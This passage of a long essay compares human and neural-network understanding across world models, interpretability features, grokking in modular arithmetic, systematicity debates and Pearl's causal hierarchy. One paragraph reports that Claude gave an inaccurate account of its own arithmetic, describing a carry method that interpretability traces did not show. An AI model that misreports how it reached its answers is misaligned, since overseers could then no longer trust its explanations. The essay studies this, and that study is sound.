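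We also overestimate how good our models are, as Keil's findings about helicopters and bicycles suggest. He and Leonid Rozenblit asked people to rate how well they understood such things, and then to explain step by step how these things work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rebecca Lawson found in 2006 that many people make basic mistakes about bicycles, such as thinking the chain goes around both wheels, which would make steering impossible.

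Comparing people with the taxi networks isn't entirely fair. A driver with a distorted mental map can still cope with detours far better than the network that completed 6% of its journeys, but she can see the streets, while the network has to keep track of its position using only a list of turns.

### A difference in kind or in degree

Incoherence is a poor candidate for a difference in kind. Among transformers trained to predict the next token, the compression scores range from 0.00 to 0.98, and they change with the training data and method. People's models of the world are incoherent too. But the results weaken the common argument that networks differ only in degree because anything that predicts this well must understand how its subject works. The taxi network trained on shortest routes predicted almost perfectly but could hardly manage a detour.

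The missing law of gravity is a stronger case for the sceptic, because a system either relies on one law for all planets or it doesn't. The orbit network may have tracked the state of the world, but it lacked what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding. That is a difference in kind between the network and Newton, but also between Kepler and Newton, so it can't be what separates networks from people. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shortening the network's view of the past was enough to switch it from ellipses to forces. This suggests what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind, which rests on a threshold in something that comes in degrees.

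A better candidate for a difference in kind may be the response to having an inconsistency pointed out. Residents of Cambridge who are told that their angles add up to more than 180 degrees will see that something is wrong and can try to correct it. The taxi and orbit networks could not do this, because they could only continue sequences of turns or positions. Language models can at least check their written conclusions against each other, but none of these experiments measured how often that corrects the underlying world model and not just the sentence.

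## Abstraction: features, rules and shortcuts inside a network

A map of Manhattan represents particular places. To treat different cases as the same in some respect, a system needs something more general, such as a concept that covers them all or a rule that gives the answer for each. Researchers have found both concepts and rules inside networks, along with many shortcuts.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

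A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in combinations of units. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for a property or thing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

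activity ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a direction, and the matching *f* is its strength. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and large *f*'s, so most *f*'s are zero for any piece of text. The longest list had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time.

One of these directions responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active in every one. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

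Researchers tested whether Claude used its Golden Gate Bridge feature by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude ordinarily said it had no physical form, but with the feature amplified it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Beckmann and Queloz think the feature works much like a concept, since it connects many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model says.

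The label may claim too much, however. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own scoring method rates the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. Naming the feature after its strongest examples therefore leaves out much of what activates it. Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that weak ones often come from related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. This seems fair, since a person may also think faintly of the bridge when someone mentions the city.

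More worryingly, the same commentary reports that only 7 of 22 safety-related features from the shortest list seemed to reappear in the longest one. This may be because the published lists left some out. But if the features really depend on the autoencoder's settings, some may reflect the tool more than they reflect Claude.

### What an English and a German sentence share

Adler borrowed a test for conceptual thought from the neurologist Karl Lashley. Recognising the letter A in different shapes takes only perceptual abstraction, but recognising that an English and a German sentence mean the same thing takes more, because the sentences need not look or sound alike.

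The bridge feature passes an easy version of this test, because it responds to sentences about the bridge in both Chinese and Greek, which look nothing alike. But it picks out only a sentence's topic, so it would presumably respond just as well to a sentence denying that the bridge is in San Francisco as to one asserting it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran a better test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in each language. So the model was using a representation of the relation that the three sentences share.

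Adler also required that concepts extend to things nobody can perceive. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for addition that seems to qualify. In computer code, the feature responded to a function named "bar" when "bar" added two numbers, but not when it multiplied them. It also responded when "bar" called another function to do the adding. When the researchers forced the feature on while Claude read a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude gave the answer as 3 and explained that the program returned the sum.

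A defender of Adler could say that this is still perceptual abstraction, applied to words instead of shapes, because sentences with the same meaning tend to appear in similar contexts and a network can detect that similarity. But people also learn words like "justice" largely from the contexts in which others use them. If detecting similar contexts is enough to group an English sentence with a German one that means the same, Lashley's test doesn't separate two kinds of thought. If it isn't enough, Claude has something more than perceptual abstraction. Either way, the test gives no reason to say that people have concepts and networks have none.

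### From stored sums to a rule

The clearest example of a network learning a rule comes from arithmetic that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. To add two numbers modulo 113, you add them as usual, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

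The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes a rotation of *ka*/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means making one rotation after the other, and since a full turn leads back to the start, there is no need to subtract 113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles *A* and *B* with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

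cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is highest when turning back by *c* leads exactly to the starting point:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), summed over the frequencies *k*

For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, the inner brackets equal 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

A single frequency would give the right answer only a tiny lead. With *k* = 1, the answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. With *k* = 14, the scores of 12 and 14 fall to 0.71, but now 5 and 21 score 0.998, because eight steps at this frequency make almost one full turn. Every frequency has near misses like these, but in different places, so adding several frequencies widens the right answer's lead. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while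 5 and 21 score about 1.4 and 12 and 14 score about −2.

A network can give answers that fit a rule without following it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a demanding standard for showing that it follows the rule: changing a part of the network should have the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the rule. Nanda and colleagues' checks partly meet this standard. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network noticeably worse, while removing everything else improved it, cutting its loss by 70%.

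They used the same technique to track memorisation and the rule separately during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it formed the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the rotations. Its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on this circuit, but its score on new sums hardly changed because the memorised answers still interfered. That score jumped only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised.

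Weight decay, a part of the training that constantly shrinks the weights, drove the change. The circuit can produce the right answers with smaller weights than a memorised list needs, so weight decay favours the circuit. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the change never happened.

### Freezing and melting

At pass 1,400 this network resembled LOOK-UP, the table of past observations. By pass 14,000, after many small adjustments to its weights, it resembled EQUATION. This counts against the idea that a system trained by small adjustments to fit examples can only store examples.

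The difference between memorising sums and using a rule also looks like a superficial difference in kind. Borderline cases aside, a network either uses a rule to get unseen sums right or it doesn't, and this seems to depend on whether something that changes gradually has passed a threshold. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump at the point where the general method becomes competitive with the memorised one.

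The change from memorising to using the rule can even be reversed. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising becomes less efficient with every extra example while the rule stays equally efficient, so there should be a critical amount of data above which the rule is more efficient. When researchers took networks that had already learned the rule and trained them further on less data than this, the networks went back to memorising.

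This example isn't enough to show that understanding in general works this way. The network learned one rule for one modulus, and it can't compute 55 + 71 modulo 114, which anyone who understands clock arithmetic could work out. In that respect it is as limited as EQUATION, which can't calculate a fall on the Moon.

The rotation method also appears in networks other than that tiny one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating network that had to add numbers shown as pictures. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that several mid-sized language models also use rotations for ordinary addition.

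### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Several calculations run in parallel. One estimates the answer at around 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, and gives 5 as the last digit of the answer. Together they produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This way of adding is unusual, but it is reliable if the estimates are good enough. The last digit is exact, so combining it with the estimate gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. People often cite this as an example of a network relying on heuristics, which is slightly unfair.

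When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace showed nothing like it. Claude probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, but nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

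Claude's misreporting of its own arithmetic doesn't by itself show that it lacks understanding, because children can do the same. In a 1998 study, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved quickly by noticing that the fives cancel. Nearly 90% of the children began answering too fast to have done the calculation while still saying that they had added and subtracted. Most of them could describe the shortcut a few problems later, whereas nothing suggests that more practice within a conversation would make Claude's account more accurate.

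### Mechanisms of uneven quality

Beckmann and Queloz think Claude's addition is typical of language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running in parallel. Othello-GPT's many local rules fit this description, as does the way Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One pathway responds to words like "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

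In a 2025 experiment, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised parts largely stopped the model from reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact. So models do seem to contain both general and specialised parts, and researchers can partly separate them.

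Beckmann and Queloz worry that nothing reliably makes a language model use its better mechanisms. A crude circuit can override a sound one, as when implausible subject matter interferes with a logical inference, and a correct answer doesn't reveal which circuit produced it. They argue that people strive for parsimony, trying to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible. They think language models don't, and that this is a reason to trust models less than people even when their answers are equally good.

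### Two identical skulls

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the problem extends to how networks represent ideas internally. They call a representation fractured if a network handles one idea through several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another.

Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produced each image, taking the position of each pixel as input and giving its colour as output. The researchers trained a second network in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same, and each shows its network's output for every input it can receive, so no test of their outputs could tell the networks apart.

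The two networks are very different inside. The bred network uses the same machinery for the left and right sides of the skull, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. The trained network builds the two sides separately out of a patchwork, and changing any weight just distorts the image. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as agreeing in everything we observe but disagreeing once someone intervenes on them. This would matter in practice for learning, because the bred network is much closer to being able to draw a different skull.

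The evidence that language models have the same problem is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of counting, but say it may only have learned enough separate methods to cover both cases. This makes their hypothesis hard to test from a model's answers alone, because correct answers fit both explanations.

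Looking inside a network gives some evidence against the idea that networks are fractured. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature Claude uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal citation. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Claude used the same piece of arithmetic for both, whereas a fractured network would have used a separate piece for each.

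The skull experiment does not easily support a difference in kind, because the well-organised skull also came from a neural network. Fracture therefore depends on how a network came about and is not inherent to networks. People chose the images at every step, so the good organisation may owe something to human taste, but it was still present in a neural network.

### How children add

Siegler studied how children aged about five to eight solve simple sums. Earlier researchers had averaged children's solution times and concluded that young children add by counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 5 becomes "5, 6, 7, 8". When Siegler looked at individual problems in 1987, he found that children did this only 36% of the time. Otherwise they remembered the answer, counted everything from one, broke the problem into easier ones or guessed. Most children used at least three of these strategies.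 In an earlier study with Jeff Shrager, about a third of preschoolers used different strategies when they met the same problem twice in one week.

Adults also use more than one method to add. Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues found in 1996 that university students remembered the answers to single-digit sums only about 71% of the time. Otherwise, they counted or worked out the answer from another sum.

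Human arithmetic can also be fractured, much as GPT-3's was. In 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked for prices and change, and the children were right 98% of the time. When the researchers later gave them the same kinds of calculations as bare sums, they got only 37% right. On the street, the children used their own methods, such as adding up the price of three coconuts at a time. On written sums, they tried to follow the procedures they had been taught at school and often got lost.

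### Do people strive for fewer principles?

Beckmann and Queloz anticipate this reply. They agree that people rely on heuristics, but say people can also override them and look for a simpler account that unifies the facts. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that when people hold several representations of one thing, they do so deliberately, knowingly and only for a while.

The studies of arithmetic don't support this as a general description of people. The students still mixed strategies after more than a decade of practice, so the mixture isn't always temporary. The children in Siegler and Stern's study switched to a shortcut before they could report using it, which makes it hard to call their choice deliberate. Children also usually develop in the opposite direction from the modular addition network. They begin with counting, which works for any whole numbers, and gradually replace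 it with a memorised table. They sensibly trade generality for speed, but they aren't searching for fewer principles.

Some people, such as Newton, do search for unifying principles. But most of us learn his unification from a teacher and would never have found it ourselves. The contrast is convincing as a claim about what science achieves, but much weaker as a claim about what separates an ordinary person from a network.

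Networks, too, can favor simpler solutions. During training, weight decay pushed the modular addition network to replace thousands of stored sums with one method, but that pressure ended when training did. Recent models can also search for compact rules while working on a problem, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own notation.

A narrower difference may remain in whether insights last. Kumar and colleagues compare human insight to having two maps and suddenly realising that they show the same place. A person can then merge the maps without any new information, and may use the merged one for the rest of her life. A model can write that two methods are equivalent, but writing it doesn't change the weights that carry out those methods. This is a real difference between people and most present models, but it seems to come from when the weights are allowed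 to change. A different training schedule might remove it, since some of a model's insights might last if developers trained it on its own conclusions.

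## Systematicity: recombining known parts in new ways

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from this fact that the mind is not a neural network, at least not at the level where it has thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this tie between abilities systematicity, and contrasted it with learning from a phrase book. You can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language like that. They called a mind with such gaps "punctate", and thought that no such minds exist.

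### The argument

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. This is a law of human minds and not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Only structured symbols explain it. The thought that John loves Mary must contain separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, which the mind can put together in another order.
4. A network either lacks such symbols or merely implements them, as a computer chip implements a program.
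5. So networks offer no alternative explanation of thought.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the third premise with a language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker could store sentences as a list or have the rule "*x R y*, where *x* and *y* are each *a* or *b*". The rule produces all four sentences. A list could contain any of 16 selections from them, and nothing about lists makes the complete one more likely. If every speaker turns out to know all four sentences, only the rule explains why.

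Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about what explains human thought. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, so no test score can refute them directly. Their argument implies a difference in kind between people and networks only if people have structured symbols and trained networks don't.

### Objections to the premises

People are not perfectly systematic. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket". David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who defended networks as models of the mind, pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it obeys the rules of English. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This is reasonable, but it makes the first premise hard to refute, and anyone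 defending a network can give the same explanation for its failures.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that animals are systematic. They were willing to bet that you won't find an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but can't learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. If they were right, systematicity doesn't separate people from other animals, and a network could have it without understanding very much.

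Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Nothing in the design of a network forces it to be systematic, because one can build a network that represents *aRb* and not *bRa*. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a defender of networks must therefore name a mechanism that ensures minds are systematic. The natural reply is that learning is the mechanism. A child hears names before and after all sorts of verbs, and would need very odd evidence to conclude that John can love but never be loved. On this view, nearly every speaker becomes systematic, though nothing makes this necessary. Adults with such gaps are extremely rare, if any exist, but reliable learning predicts this just as well as a law that minds must be systematic.

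Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagined a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and a few verbs. Someone could program it to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a program needs an extra restriction, so symbols make a mind systematic by default. But this answer relies on a preference for simplicity, which training can also give a neural network, as weight decay did in the network that learned to add.

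Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the claim that networks lack structure, because researchers had already built many networks that represent it. In one scheme, by Paul Smolensky, each person and each role is a list of numbers, and the network represents who loves whom as

John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping the two names gives "Mary loves John", and the numbers for John are the same in both.

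Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a network of this sort merely implements symbols. That is a serious objection to a rival theory of the mind, but not to the view that networks can understand as people do, because a network that implements structured symbols has what Fodor and Pylyshyn argue people have. Researchers can also test for implementation. Geiger and colleagues, for example, describe a small network of ordinary units that implements a logic circuit by their standard.

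### Learning to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the old argument experimentally. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words. A network had to translate each command into actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The networks were recurrent, an older design that reads a command one word at a time.

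When the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But most of the test commands closely resembled ones from training, so the researchers made the test harder in two ways.

In one test, they trained networks on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When they gave it the correct length of each answer, it got 60.2% right, so stopping too early explained only some of its errors.

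The other test was much closer to John and Mary. The networks learned "jump" only on its own, but learned "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. When the researchers did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%, because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had seen how to use it.

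The successful networks also had odd gaps in what they could do. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". This is almost exactly the kind of punctate mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people never have.

The test was harsh, though. A person knows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but the network had no other evidence about "jump", as Lake and Baroni acknowledged. When they added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training, the score on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the network could learn to recombine "jump", but only gradually, whereas someone who knows the rule for "twice" can apply it to a new verb at once.

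According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), later methods reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN, but they needed extra training data or drastic changes to the network's design. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues instead gave a version of GPT-3 just 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into parts and translate them in turn. The model got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the one with longer commands. It had been trained on an enormous amount of text, and the examples showed it how to divide the problem, so this isn't evidence that it would have recombined the parts unprompted.

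### A network that practised recombining

Lake and Baroni later tried to train systematicity directly. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they first tested people on an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

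Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then interpreted 10 new instructions. They got 80.7% right overall, and 72.5% right when the answer had to be longer than any in the examples. Their mistakes followed patterns. Some people treated every word as the name of one colour, and some kept the colours in the order of the words even when "kiki" meant that the order should be reversed.

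The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 tasks, each with a different invented language, which gave it practice at working out new words from a few examples. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it the language that people had learned. When it sampled its answers, it got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% of the longer ones right. It made no mistakes when it always gave its most likely answer.

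The network also made the same types of mistake as people, but the researchers had put such mistakes into its training at roughly the rate people make them. Its correct answers are better evidence, because they were in a language that was new to it.

Practice also solved the problem with "jump". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of those SCAN commands wrong, while one that had practised with words whose meanings kept changing got 0.22% wrong. But the second transformer failed completely on the commands that need longer answers.

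### What the practice left out

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the 2023 network that was trained only on correct answers and that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same rules and examples but generated 100 new instructions at random, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

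Its success also depended on things that shouldn't matter. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green but only 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples improved its scores but didn't remove such gaps.

The clearest failure concerned repetition. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating a colour two to eight times, though it did worse as the number grew. It couldn't learn a word for producing nine circles of a colour, or just one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn rules of that length either.

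The critics didn't give the new instructions to people, so we don't know how many of the instructions people would get wrong. But someone who can repeat a colour eight times could almost certainly learn to repeat it nine times. Lake and Baroni had already said that their method doesn't extend to languages unlike those used in training, and the critics show that even a small difference can be enough to make it fail.

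Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even a network without these failures wouldn't be enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument unless someone explained why the network was systematic. They read the argument correctly, but this means it can't show from behaviour alone that such a network differs from us.

### Newer models

GPT-4, now an old model, scored only 58% on the invented language in the 2023 study. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that language models trained on large amounts of text can recombine what they learn from examples in a prompt much as people do, without special training on invented languages. One suggestion is that ordinary text is varied enough to give them practice at recombining.

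Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further and gave models no examples, only a description of the rules of a fictional language. They chose rules that clashed with familiar patterns of text. Models sometimes produced translations that matched the answer key exactly, and for every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. Performance was very uneven, and the models, which included GPT-4o, were not recent. Still, the results count against the idea that models can only reuse common sequences of words.

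The leading models' success on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules, shows that they can recombine a good deal. But *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) still describes language models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Its remedy is a harness, a program that controls what the model sees at each step and runs the code the model writes. In the harness that worked best, the model writes a short program that cuts a long document into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, so the model never reads the whole document at once.

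Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, it improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. With a harness that divided each long task among copies of the model, its scores on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones, because each copy still received a short, familiar piece. The method also carried over between subjects, as training the model to find texts in a similar style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

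The model itself writes the program that does the recombining. A sceptic could take the program's use of explicit symbols as a victory for Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they didn't think that people who need pencil and paper for a long sentence lack the underlying ability. It would be inconsistent to treat a model's use of notes and programs as evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Believable conclusions

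Fodor and Pylyshyn applied their argument to reasoning as well. If a mind can draw one inference, they said, it should generally be able to draw others of the same logical form. Psychologists have known for decades that people often don't. Consider two arguments:

- No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.
- No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

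Both arguments have the same form and are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Believability helps people judge validity only when it agrees with logic. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about dogs, but only 56% of those with unbelievable conclusions. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, compared with 10% when it wasn't.

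Language models show the same effect. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave such arguments to people and to several models, and both were more accurate when the content supported the logic. In 2024, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more logical than people on syllogisms, though they still made some mistakes that people typically make.

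Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for the cause inside GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They found a circuit that carries out a simple syllogism by suppressing the term that the two premises share, which leaves the terms that belong in the conclusion. The circuit worked with meaningless letters as well as with words. But other parts of the model, which carry common knowledge, also influenced the answer and could bias it towards what is usually true. A model with a sound circuit for a task can therefore still fail to be systematic, because it has the mixture of good and bad mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

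Something similar may happen in people. Many psychologists think a quick response based on belief competes with slower reasoning about an argument's form. The resemblance in behaviour doesn't prove that the mechanisms are alike, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards. But if a person who rejects the argument about vitamins still counts as having the logical ability, a wrong answer from a model doesn't show that it lacks the ability either.

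### Kind, reliability or acquisition

How networks acquire the ability clearly matters. Two transformers of much the same design got 99% and 0.2% of the "jump" commands wrong, mainly because of a difference in practice. People could already recombine invented words when the experiment began, while the network first had to train on 100,000 languages. But the people were adults, which makes this contrast less sharp than it looks. Lake and Baroni point out that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics and logic.

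People and neural networks also differ in reliability, at least for the networks researchers have examined closely. People make mistakes when they are distracted, have too much to remember or are swayed by their beliefs. The 2023 network failed, much more strangely, because a rule was slightly longer than any in its training. Large language models have far more varied training and fail less narrowly, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that long or unfamiliar combinations still cause trouble when a model has to handle them all at once.

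The case for a difference in kind is weaker. A network that can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" differs in kind from a person, but training can close such gaps, so they are not inherent to networks. There could still be a difference in kind if something in the human mind makes systematicity inevitable, because a network that is systematic only because of its training would lack it. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that systematicity is guaranteed from the absence of minds that can understand one such sentence without the other, but very reliable learning would also explain that absence. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether a child who grew up with sufficiently strange evidence could learn to understand only one of the sentences, and nobody could ethically run that experiment.

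## Causes: predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so anyone who watches barometers can predict rain, but pushing the needle down by hand won't make it rain. A learner that has only watched could be an excellent forecaster without knowing that. Some researchers think neural networks have this limitation in everything they learn. If these researchers are right, networks can't answer the "what if" questions that many philosophers treat as a mark of understanding.

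### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he uses the example of a shop where people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The three levels correspond to questions like these:

- Seeing: how likely is a customer to buy floss, given that she buys toothpaste? In symbols, *P*(*y* | *x*).
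- Doing: how likely would customers be to buy floss if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste? This is *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that someone sets *X* from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it.
- Imagining: a customer bought both yesterday. Would she have bought floss if toothpaste had cost twice as much? This is *P*(*Y*ₓ = *y* | *x*′, *y*′), the chance that *Y* would have been *y* under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

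*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example in which observing patients and intervening lead to opposite advice about a drug. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. It looks good because doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only people with that resistance have in this population.

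### One coin, two explanations

Suppose *Z* is the toss of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are two possible explanations of how *X* and *Y* depend on it:

- Model A: *X* copies *Z*, and *Y* copies *X*.
- Model B: *X* and *Y* both copy *Z*.

In both models, all three are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Watching another million tosses wouldn't help anyone tell the models apart, and neither would a bigger computer. But if someone reaches in and sets *X* to 1, the models come apart:

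Model A: *P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) = 1

Model B: *P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) = ½

In model A, *Y* still copies *X*, while in model B *Y* still follows the coin. A few trials are usually enough to tell the two models apart, because *Y* can be 0 only in model B.

Bareinboim and colleagues generalise this example in their causal hierarchy theorem. They prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. However much someone has observed, a different set of causes could always have produced the same observations but responded differently to some intervention. In the same way, experimental results are almost never enough to answer every question about what would have happened. The exceptions at this second step are so rare that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

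Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. We can't find out which is true by repeating the trial, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

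### The argument from passive data

The theorem seems to support an argument for a difference in kind:

1. Passive data can't settle what would happen if someone intervened.
2. Networks learn only from passive data.
3. People intervene in the world and imagine alternatives.
4. So people have causal knowledge that networks lack altogether, and more data of the same sort won't supply it.

The first premise is true of data alone, but a learner can combine data with assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers often rule out some causal models in advance, sometimes from expert knowledge.

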